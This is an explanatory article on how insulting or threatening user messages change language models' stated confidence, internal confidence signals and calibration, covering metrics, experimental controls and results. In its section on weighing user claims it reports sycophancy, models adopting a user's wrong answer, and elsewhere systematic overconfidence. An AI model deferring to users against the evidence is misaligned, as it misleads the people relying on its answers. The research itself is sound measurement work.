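# How hostile or threatening user framing changes the confidence and calibration of language models

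## Stated confidence, internal confidence and calibration

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question and give a confidence level for the answer. Hostile framing is wording in a user's message that insults, belittles, threatens or angrily commands the model. An insult carries no information about the question, so in principle it should not change the answer or the reported confidence. Whether it does is an empirical question, and "confidence" can refer to several different measurements.

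Suppose one user writes, "Could you tell me which city is the capital of Australia, and how sure you are?" Another writes, "You useless machine, which city is the capital of Australia, and how sure are you?" The right answer to both is Canberra, but the replies could differ. The model could answer Sydney to the rude user, which would be a change in accuracy. It could answer Canberra both times but state 95% confidence to the polite user and 80% to the rude one. It could add or drop hedging words such as "perhaps", or it could abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of evidence or knowledge. The probabilities that the model computes for "Canberra" and "Sydney" could also shift, even if the reply stayed the same word for word.

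The percentage is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or linguistic confidence. The probabilities under the text are one form of internal confidence, an estimate that researchers draw from token probabilities, repeated samples or hidden activations. Calibration is how closely either kind of confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Measuring calibration requires a large set of questions with known answers, not just the one about Australia.

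### How models state their confidence

Researchers usually measure a model's stated confidence by asking it for a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 commercial models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) end every multiple-choice question by asking for an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. Their prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among four options. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask for a probability for each option, with the probabilities adding up to one.

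A model can also state its confidence by picking a phrase. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offer seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assign them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. The researchers chose these values themselves, so a model that answers "somewhat high" won't necessarily be right two times in three.

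Most users don't ask a model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase, but judge it from the prose. Researchers therefore search replies for wording that signals confidence or doubt. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, uses one flag for hedging and another for overconfident language. Such flags are crude because they treat a considered "perhaps" the same as a throwaway one.

Studies also differ in how they handle replies with no usable number. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies in which models answered with phrases such as "maybe". ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25% confidence. If an insult made a model refuse more often, discarding the refusals would hide the change, while counting them as guesses would make it look like a fall in confidence.

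A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and reworded the request in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. Neither was rude, but scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports a similar effect in three older models, where instructions to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed the confidence but not the accuracy. An experiment on insults therefore needs a harmless rewording for comparison, or it may attribute to hostility an effect that any rewording would have had.

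### Internal signals

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question researchers can take the logits $z$ for the option letters alone and normalize over them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

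With logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for the options A to D, option A gets a softmax probability of 0.81. The method needs the logits, or at least the log-probabilities of the leading tokens, and commercial services often withhold them. For GPT-4o, Michael and colleagues could see only the top five tokens. They also ran into a deeper problem when a model reasons in writing before answering. Once the model has written that the answer is C, the next letter is almost certain to be C, whether or not it is correct, so the probability mostly reflects the conclusion already written.

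Answers longer than a letter call for a sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Long answers would look doubtful merely because they multiply more numbers below one, so researchers normalize for length by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.32 and the length-normalized likelihood is 0.75. This signal also requires token probabilities. Its weakness is that it scores wording rather than meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains that a model can be nearly certain of each token, given the ones before it, and still be unsure about the meaning of the whole answer.

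P(True) avoids the effect of an answer's wording by asking a yes-or-no question. Researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". This also requires access to token probabilities, and it measures the model's tendency to endorse an answer, which training can raise or lower. Meyer and colleagues had no access to probabilities, so their "P(True)" is a number that the model wrote in a second call, which makes it stated confidence in the sense used here. On DeepSeek Flash, this number averaged 0.78 when 91% of the answers were correct, while the confidence that the model stated along with its answer was close to the actual accuracy.

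Semantic entropy needs no view of the probabilities in its simplest form, only repeated answers. The researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on, then groups the answers by meaning. A second model does the grouping: two answers belong together if each implies the other. With $q_c$ as the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

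Five sampled answers that all name Canberra have a semantic entropy of 0. Three for Canberra and two for Sydney give 0.97 bits, and five different cities give 2.32, the maximum for five samples. High entropy indicates low confidence. The measure misses a mistake that the model makes every time, because identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0. Meyer and colleagues used a simpler check, whether three further samples matched the original answer, and found that all three matched for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records the average token probability alongside semantic entropy because a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer may still give its words a low probability.

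A linear probe goes further in. As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden activations. The probe is a small classifier that weighs these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $h$ holds the activations, $w$ and $b$ are the weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers recorded activations at selected tokens in every layer across 3,000 trivia trials and fitted a logistic regression to the labels "correct" and "incorrect". They used fivefold cross-validation, which tests each probe on trials that it did not see in training. This method requires access to the model's internal activations and a set of graded answers.

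Probes often predict correctness better than stated confidence does, as *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports for three domains, but this doesn't show that they measure what a model believes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can score well across questions just by recognizing the hard ones. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. When the researchers moved it from factual questions to the mathematics problems of MATH-500, its ranking of answers remained reliable, but its probabilities did not.

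So none of these signals can serve as the ground truth for how certain a model is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports only weak agreement between stated confidence and token probabilities, and explicitly treats token probabilities as a proxy. If stated confidence fell after an insult while an internal signal stayed the same, researchers would have to check both against correct answers to learn which better tracked the model's chances of being right.

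### Measuring calibration

The simplest summary is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive result is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. This average can mislead, because a model that is far too sure on half the questions and far too timid on the other half comes out near zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group without its sign, and averages the gaps by group size:

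$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, an accuracy of 80%. It gives the other five at 70% confidence and gets one right, an accuracy of 20%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.50, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. Mean confidence is 80% and overall accuracy is 50%, so overconfidence is also 0.30. The two figures are equal because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups.

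The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared error of each answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The confidence $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the ten answers above score 0.29.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

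$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, 8 are ties and 1 is the wrong way round, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. That is respectable ranking from a badly overconfident model. Keeping the same ten answers and changing only the confidence attached to them separates the three measures:

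| Confidence in the two groups | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for all ten | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the confidence numbers are corrected but the ranking is unchanged. The bottom row has a perfect ECE but is useless for telling good answers from bad. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can drive its ECE toward zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. They also note that ECE depends on where the researcher draws the group boundaries, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

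Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a case in which a model's forecasts ranked problems fairly well but were very badly calibrated. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of settling, and put a probability on each. An audit left 87 valid problems. The mean forecast was 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%. The ECE was 0.51 and the Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% for every problem would have given. Yet the AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The case is extreme because the model forecast its success before any attempt and chose its own problems, which tends to select the ones whose odds it had overrated.

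### How well current models are calibrated without hostility

Three older papers shaped the field. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True) and showed that models carry usable information about whether their own answers are correct. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, for models fine-tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidence was generally too high. The models in those papers are long out of date, but one of their themes still holds. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more accurate and worse calibrated. Across six open-weight models on a standard knowledge test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average ECE for token probabilities of about 0.06 before that training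 and about 0.22 after it with the usual chat format.

The broadest recent baseline for stated confidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who preregistered their analysis plan. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, all in neutral language. Mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an average overconfidence of nine points, but the gap differed greatly between hard and easy questions. The table gives stated confidence, then accuracy, for five of the models on logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT) and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

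| Model | LSAT logic: confidence / accuracy | SAT reading: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% / 38% | 86% / 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 83% / 99% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 93% / 99% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got about a third right, than on the reading questions, where it got nearly all of them right. But difficulty depends on the model. The puzzles were easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident on both sets. The LSAT percentages are rough because they come from only 86 questions.

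Different question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, models averaged 34% confidence when the real probability was 10%. For the twenty-year margin, they averaged 81% when the real probability was 92%. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It requires no special bias. If confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

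Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others. Some of them had probably memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorization in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers with no such signs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics, with underconfidence on the easier MATH-500 problems and overconfidence on the harder AIME 2026 problems, even after training meant to improve calibration.

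The evidence on newer models is more fragmentary and doesn't show steady improvement. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and the Claude model was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as the Pro model, scored 0.367. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would have scored 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 had an ECE of 0.73 on questions it answered with 23% accuracy.

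*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested two stronger systems as agents that answer questions from a folder of financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98%, but was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 gave most of its answers a confidence in the same range, and for those answers its average confidence and accuracy were both about 95%. The test was small, with 41 questions run three times each, and its grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which would exaggerate overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports for nine recent model families.

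None of these experiments used hostile wording, but their results affect how to interpret experiments that do. Suppose an insult lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by 10 percentage points without changing its answers. On the LSAT puzzles, its confidence would fall from 86% to 76%, slightly closer to its accuracy of 36%, so the insult would appear to improve calibration. On the SAT questions, where its stated confidence was already 14 points below its accuracy, the gap would widen to 24 points.

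## What a hostile message contains and how experiments isolate its tone

Suppose a model has answered A to a multiple-choice question and the user replies, "You idiot, that's wrong, it's B. Give me a straight answer or I'll shut you down." If the model now states a different confidence, the insult is only one possible cause, because the message also contains a contradiction ("that's wrong"), a proposed answer ("it's B"), a command ("Give me a straight answer") and a threat ("or I'll shut you down"). A polite user could also contradict the model and propose B. Linguists make similar distinctions. Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025) searched 11.5 million words of everyday British conversation for a set of stock impolite phrases that includes insults, threats and dismissals.

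### Which parts carry information

The contradiction has the best claim to change the model's confidence, because users sometimes object for the good reason that the answer is wrong. How much an objection should count depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

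Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer A, which is odds of 4 to 1, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. An objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, so the model's confidence in A should fall to 57%. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, its confidence should stay at 80%.

Real objections fall somewhere in between. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions that models wrote with and without a user's feedback, and found that the revisions with feedback fixed the fault in question significantly more often. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from using real users' complaints to improve a model.

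If the user says only "that's wrong", the model has no new reason to prefer B to C or D, but if the user adds "it's B", most of the probability that the original answer loses should go to B. B could also become more likely just because the letter now appears in the prompt, not because the model treats the user's claim as evidence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how four recent models weigh such claims, using prompts with no hostility. They took questions that the models got right, added a claim that a particular wrong option was correct, and varied who made it. Models followed a credible outside source far more often than the user, and the user more often than a neutral third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record.

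In a further test, half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model that holds firm against an angry user may therefore be hard to persuade in general, rather than good at judging claims. To separate these explanations, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses two kinds of reply, one that only insists the answer is wrong and one that gives evidence for the correct answer. *BASIL* (2025) offers a more formal test, which compares the change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule allows.

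The command concerns only the form of the answer, so a model that follows it should drop "perhaps" and commit to an option without changing its percentage. Hedging and abstention are sensitive to instructions in any case. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites several experiments in which the way a prompt offered abstention mattered more than the stakes.

A threat changes the consequences of the model's response but not the probability that A is correct. The threat in this message is a penalty for hedging, which gives the model a reason to commit to an answer. "I'll shut you down if you're wrong" would instead give it a reason to abstain when unsure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models mostly kept answering even as the stated penalty for errors rose.

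The remaining part of the message is the insult. It may show that the user is unhappy with the answer, but "that's wrong" already shows this, and an insult that comes before any answer can't show it. A rational answerer would ignore the insult, but a model might not, for example if insults in its training text tended to follow mistakes.

### Controls

To isolate the insult, an experiment has to keep the rest of the message fixed. Each message below would follow the same answer to the same question.

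| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | That's wrong, it's B. Please answer again. |
| Hostile | You idiot. That's wrong, it's B. Please answer again. |
| Friendly | Thanks, friend. That's wrong, it's B. Please answer again. |
| Irrelevant | It's Tuesday. That's wrong, it's B. Please answer again. |
| Insult without contradiction | You idiot. Please answer again. |
| Request alone | Please answer again. |

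The hostile and irrelevant versions have the same number of words, so a difference between them isn't due to length. If the friendly version shifts confidence as much as the hostile one, and in the same direction, hostility doesn't explain the shift. The last two rows measure the effect of the insult when nobody has disputed the answer. Measuring the effects of commands and threats requires separate pairs of messages.

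Zhang and colleagues put a sentence or two of criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the task, with three wordings of each. One irrelevant cue was about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Irrelevant text raised stated confidence about as much as criticism did, so comparing criticism only with no text would have attributed to hostility an increase that irrelevant text also produced. The criticism also differed in more than tone, because two of its three wordings asserted that the model's earlier answers were wrong. Only the third was an insult, a claim that the model knew nothing about logic or math.

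Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked the same 570 questions in seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, and recorded accuracy. Their neutral version has no added text, so any difference between it and another version could come from the tone or from the extra words. Their threats also include insults. One calls the model the worst of all scumbags before it mentions death, and no analysis of the results can separate the effect of the threat from that of the insult.

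Other studies have controlled the content more tightly. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4o to write one emotional sentence to go before each question, with instructions not to change the numbers, facts or difficulty. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of short scenes for studying emotion inside models, goes further by pairing each emotional scene with a neutral version that has the same characters and objects and roughly the same length. In one emotional scene, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and throws the papers across the floor, while in the neutral version he updates a spreadsheet. The same method would work for angry and calm user messages.

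*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) comes close to testing tone alone, though it measured opinions rather than confidence. Simulated social media users, each run by a language model, read a friend's post in favor of remote work. In the aggressive version, the friend added that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. The researchers made 20 model calls for each combination of tone and starting opinion. Among readers who disagreed with the post, the average shift toward the friend's view fell from 0.23 to 0.06 in the aggressive version. The dismissive sentence added no argument, but it made the post longer, and the experiment had no version with an irrelevant sentence added for comparison.

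Name-calling can be friendly banter, according to a guide to impoliteness from Lancaster University, so researchers should check that their wording reads as hostile, for instance by asking people to rate it. They also need several wordings for each tone, because one insult is a poor basis for a claim about insults in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a statistical model that treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population, so that the result applies to similar insults as well as the ones tested.

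Repeated sampling accounts for randomness in the model's output. With one reply per prompt, chance differences can be mistaken for effects of the prompt, a problem that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traces to an old mistake in experimental psychology. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs per tone, with accuracy ranging from 86.8% to 89.1% for neutral prompts and from 88.1% to 89.8% for rude ones. A single run of each could have shown rude prompts scoring three points higher or one point lower. Repeated runs don't always help, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in all ten of Dobariya and Kumar's runs, so they had to test for differences question by question.

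### How much confidence moves when the meaning stays the same

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much harmless rewording changes the confidence of 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence across wordings that led to the same answer, then averaged over questions. For stated confidence, this average was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

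It was 0.087 when they varied the request for confidence instead. The seven versions used different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked for a phrase such as "highly likely". An experiment on hostility should therefore keep that request identical in every condition, because a version such as "How sure are you, genius?" changes how confidence is measured as well as the tone.

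Some internal signals varied more than stated confidence when only the answer instruction changed. Sequence likelihood varied by 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the question set, and one probe varied by 0.08 to 0.14. A gap between stated and internal confidence after an insult could therefore come from an internal signal that shifts with any rewording.

Stated confidence also varied widely in some cases, despite the small average. On a question about the element with the symbol Ti, a large Mistral model gave equivalent answers to all ten prompts, but stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five. The average also excludes wordings that changed the answer, which made up between 12% and 36% of the total, depending on the question set. The rewordings were mild, and Xia and colleagues note that stronger ones are hard to write without changing the meaning.

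The 0.014 figure describes the spread on a single question, so it is not a threshold that the effect of an insult must exceed. Because random spread mostly cancels out over a thousand questions, a shift of 0.01 in the mean could be real. The fair comparison is with the largest shift in the mean that any neutral wording produces.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found much greater instability when they also changed the response format. They asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the choice, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the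 minimum for treating the three as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

Of the 15,000 stated confidence values, 13,121 were 90 or above. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. The models declined to answer 27% of those questions. Stated confidence also had almost no correlation (0.09) with a probe's estimate, although this probe predicted whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether an answer was correct.

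Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, taken from the labels and rescaled, with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.03 against 0.07. But it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28% and separated right answers from wrong ones less well, so its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. An insult could similarly make a model's confidence vary less between right and wrong answers while the ECE stayed low.

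### A worked example

Take a model that answers the same 1,000 questions after a neutral message and after a hostile one. The numbers are invented.

| | Neutral | Hostile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Internal confidence | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Overconfidence (stated minus accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Stated minus internal confidence | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.06 |

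Overconfidence more than doubles, and the increase has two sources. With $s$ for stated confidence and $a$ for accuracy,

$$\Delta(s-a)=\Delta s-\Delta a=0.05-(-0.02)=0.07$$

Higher stated confidence accounts for 0.05 of the increase and lower accuracy for 0.02. Internal confidence falls by 0.01, half as much as accuracy. Because stated confidence rises while internal confidence falls, the gap between them triples.

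A study that recorded only accuracy would find a drop of two points and might conclude that hostility does little harm, missing the larger part of the problem. A study that recorded only stated confidence would find the rise of 0.05 but couldn't show whether accuracy had risen by the same amount, which would have left overconfidence unchanged. Counting hedging words might show fewer instances of "perhaps", but it would measure none of the five quantities in the table. Recording both stated confidence and accuracy would still miss the wider gap between stated and internal confidence.

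Sampling noise can also easily hide the drop in accuracy. If each tone is tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the drop is about 0.018, nearly as large as the drop itself. When both tones use the same questions, only answers that change between right and wrong affect the measured drop. If 60 go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the standard error is about 0.010.

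If a message contradicts the model's answer, changes in confidence are harder to interpret. Suppose the user says "it's B" and the model switches from A to B, reporting a confidence of 0.85 before the message and 0.90 after it. The first number refers to A and the second to B, so the model's confidence in A may have fallen sharply even though the average reported confidence rose. Asking for the probability of every option before and after the message would reveal this.

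## Insults and disbelief before the question: effects on stated confidence

When hostile text comes before the question, the model has no earlier answer to revise, so the text's effect on confidence is easier to study than the effect of a contradiction. But few researchers have tested such text and also recorded confidence. The closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, compares criticism, approval and irrelevant text. In most other relevant experiments, the user is polite but expresses disbelief or suggests a wrong answer.

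### Criticism, approval and nonsense

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the names of the base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Because a base model continues the text it receives, the researchers' standard prompt for such models shows the format with two sample questions, including answers and confidence scores. The cue came before these samples. The eight tasks ranged from judging grammar to general knowledge, and each had a fixed set of possible answers. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

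The three criticisms were a claim that the last answer was "full of mistakes", a claim that the model's earlier responses were "totally wrong", and an insult: "You don't know anything about logic, reasoning, math or grammar. That's total crap." The approving cues praised earlier answers or called the model a genius. The irrelevant cues included the sentence about the toaster and a claim that square circles can run faster than triangles.

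The table gives averages over the three wordings of each cue. The correlation is between stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen answer, and the p-values compare each row with the first. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added text had no effect.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence | p | Correlation with token probability | p |
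|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.428 | – | 0.266 | – |
| Criticism | 8.612 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.006 |
| Approval | 8.807 | 0.001 | 0.130 | 0.024 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.654 | 0.021 | 0.178 | 0.005 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.396 | 0.793 | 0.223 | 0.226 |

Criticism raised stated confidence by 0.184 points, or slightly less than two percentage points. But irrelevant text raised it by 0.226 points, so the rise can't be attributed to hostility. The statistics are consistent with a comparison of 24 pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and task. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for the two increases overlap almost completely, running from about 0.02 to 0.35 for criticism and from about 0.04 to 0.42 for irrelevant text.

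Any extra sentence may raise confidence by about 0.2 points, with its content making a further difference. If so, praise added another 0.15 points and criticism took away a tiny 0.04. Zhang and colleagues don't test the cues against each other, though. The table also contains eight tests, and a strict correction for that number would require a p-value below about 0.006. The rise in confidence after praise meets that threshold, as do the drops in correlation after criticism and irrelevant text, but the rise in confidence after criticism does not.

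The drop in correlation is more striking. After criticism, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability was about half what it had been. Irrelevant text again produced most of the effect, lowering the correlation by 0.088, compared with 0.120 for criticism. The critical content therefore accounts for at most 0.032, which is a small difference for samples of 200 questions or fewer. When the researchers drew random samples of 200 questions from larger sets, the typical estimate for a single model and task was off by about 0.025. Averaging over 24 such combinations reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

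The average for criticism combines the insult with two accusations of error, so we can't tell what effect the insult had on its own. The average would be the same if each accusation had raised confidence by 0.276 points and the insult had done nothing. The results also don't include accuracy or ECE for each cue, so we can't tell how calibration changed.

The experiment also used base models, so its results may not apply to chatbots. Chat models are trained to treat an insult in a user's message as something the user said to them. Here the insult is a line at the top of a document, followed by two solved examples and then the question. Two of the three criticisms also refer to earlier answers that don't exist. The same words might affect a chat model more strongly or not at all.

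The last row of the table shows an attempted remedy, in which the researchers told the models to make sure their stated confidence reflected the softmax probabilities from the final layer. Neither the confidence nor the correlation changed significantly compared with the plain prompt. This suggests that these models couldn't report their own token probabilities on request, but because the baseline was the plain prompt, it doesn't show whether the instruction could undo the effect of an insult.

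### Scores that bunch near the top

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that some information about the internal signal is lost when the model writes its score. This could explain why such different sentences all raise confidence and lower its correlation with token probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 to its answers to three questions. If it writes scores of 7, 8 and 9, a reader can still tell which answer is the most doubtful. If it writes 9 each time, the mean rises from 8 to 9 and the scores no longer show any difference between the answers.

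This would explain both columns of the table if the added sentences pushed more scores into the same few high values. This experiment can't confirm that, because the results for the cues include only the mean score and not the spread. The researchers' wider analysis partly supports the explanation. They fitted regressions to 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, and found that a wider spread of scores went with a higher correlation. But after they controlled for the spread and other factors, a higher mean also went with a slightly higher correlation, so a rise in the mean isn't enough to explain the drop.

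Token probabilities may have changed as well as stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a confidence score from one of their prompts, the average token probability that base models gave their chosen answers rose from 0.57 to 0.62, while accuracy stayed the same. If removing a neutral request can have this effect, adding an insult might do something similar. Without the token probabilities for each cue, we can't tell whether they changed more than stated confidence did.

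Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token probabilities even without any cues. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions across all the combinations they tested, which were drawn from 30 models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The correlation was 0.48 when they first averaged each model's confidence over a whole task. Stated confidence can therefore be higher on tasks where token probabilities are higher and still be a poor guide to which answers to distrust within a task.

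Instruction-tuned chat models had an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for the base versions. The instruction-tuned models' token probabilities also clustered near 1, averaging about 0.88. If the insult experiment were repeated on these models, stated confidence and token probability would both have little room to rise, so a fall would be easier to detect.

In two comparisons between model generations, the correlation rose or fell with the standard deviation of the base model's scores. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation for the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation for the eight-billion-parameter base model rose from 1.16 to 1.32, and the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. These are associations, since the developers changed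 many other things between versions.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 for the three questions above would rank them correctly but be far too low. In the regressions, the average distance between stated confidence and token probability was larger when the spread was wider. In one of the eight tasks, the model picks a humorous misspelling of a film or band name. The two measures were fairly highly correlated on this task, even though the models often chose wrongly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both depended on how familiar the spelling was.

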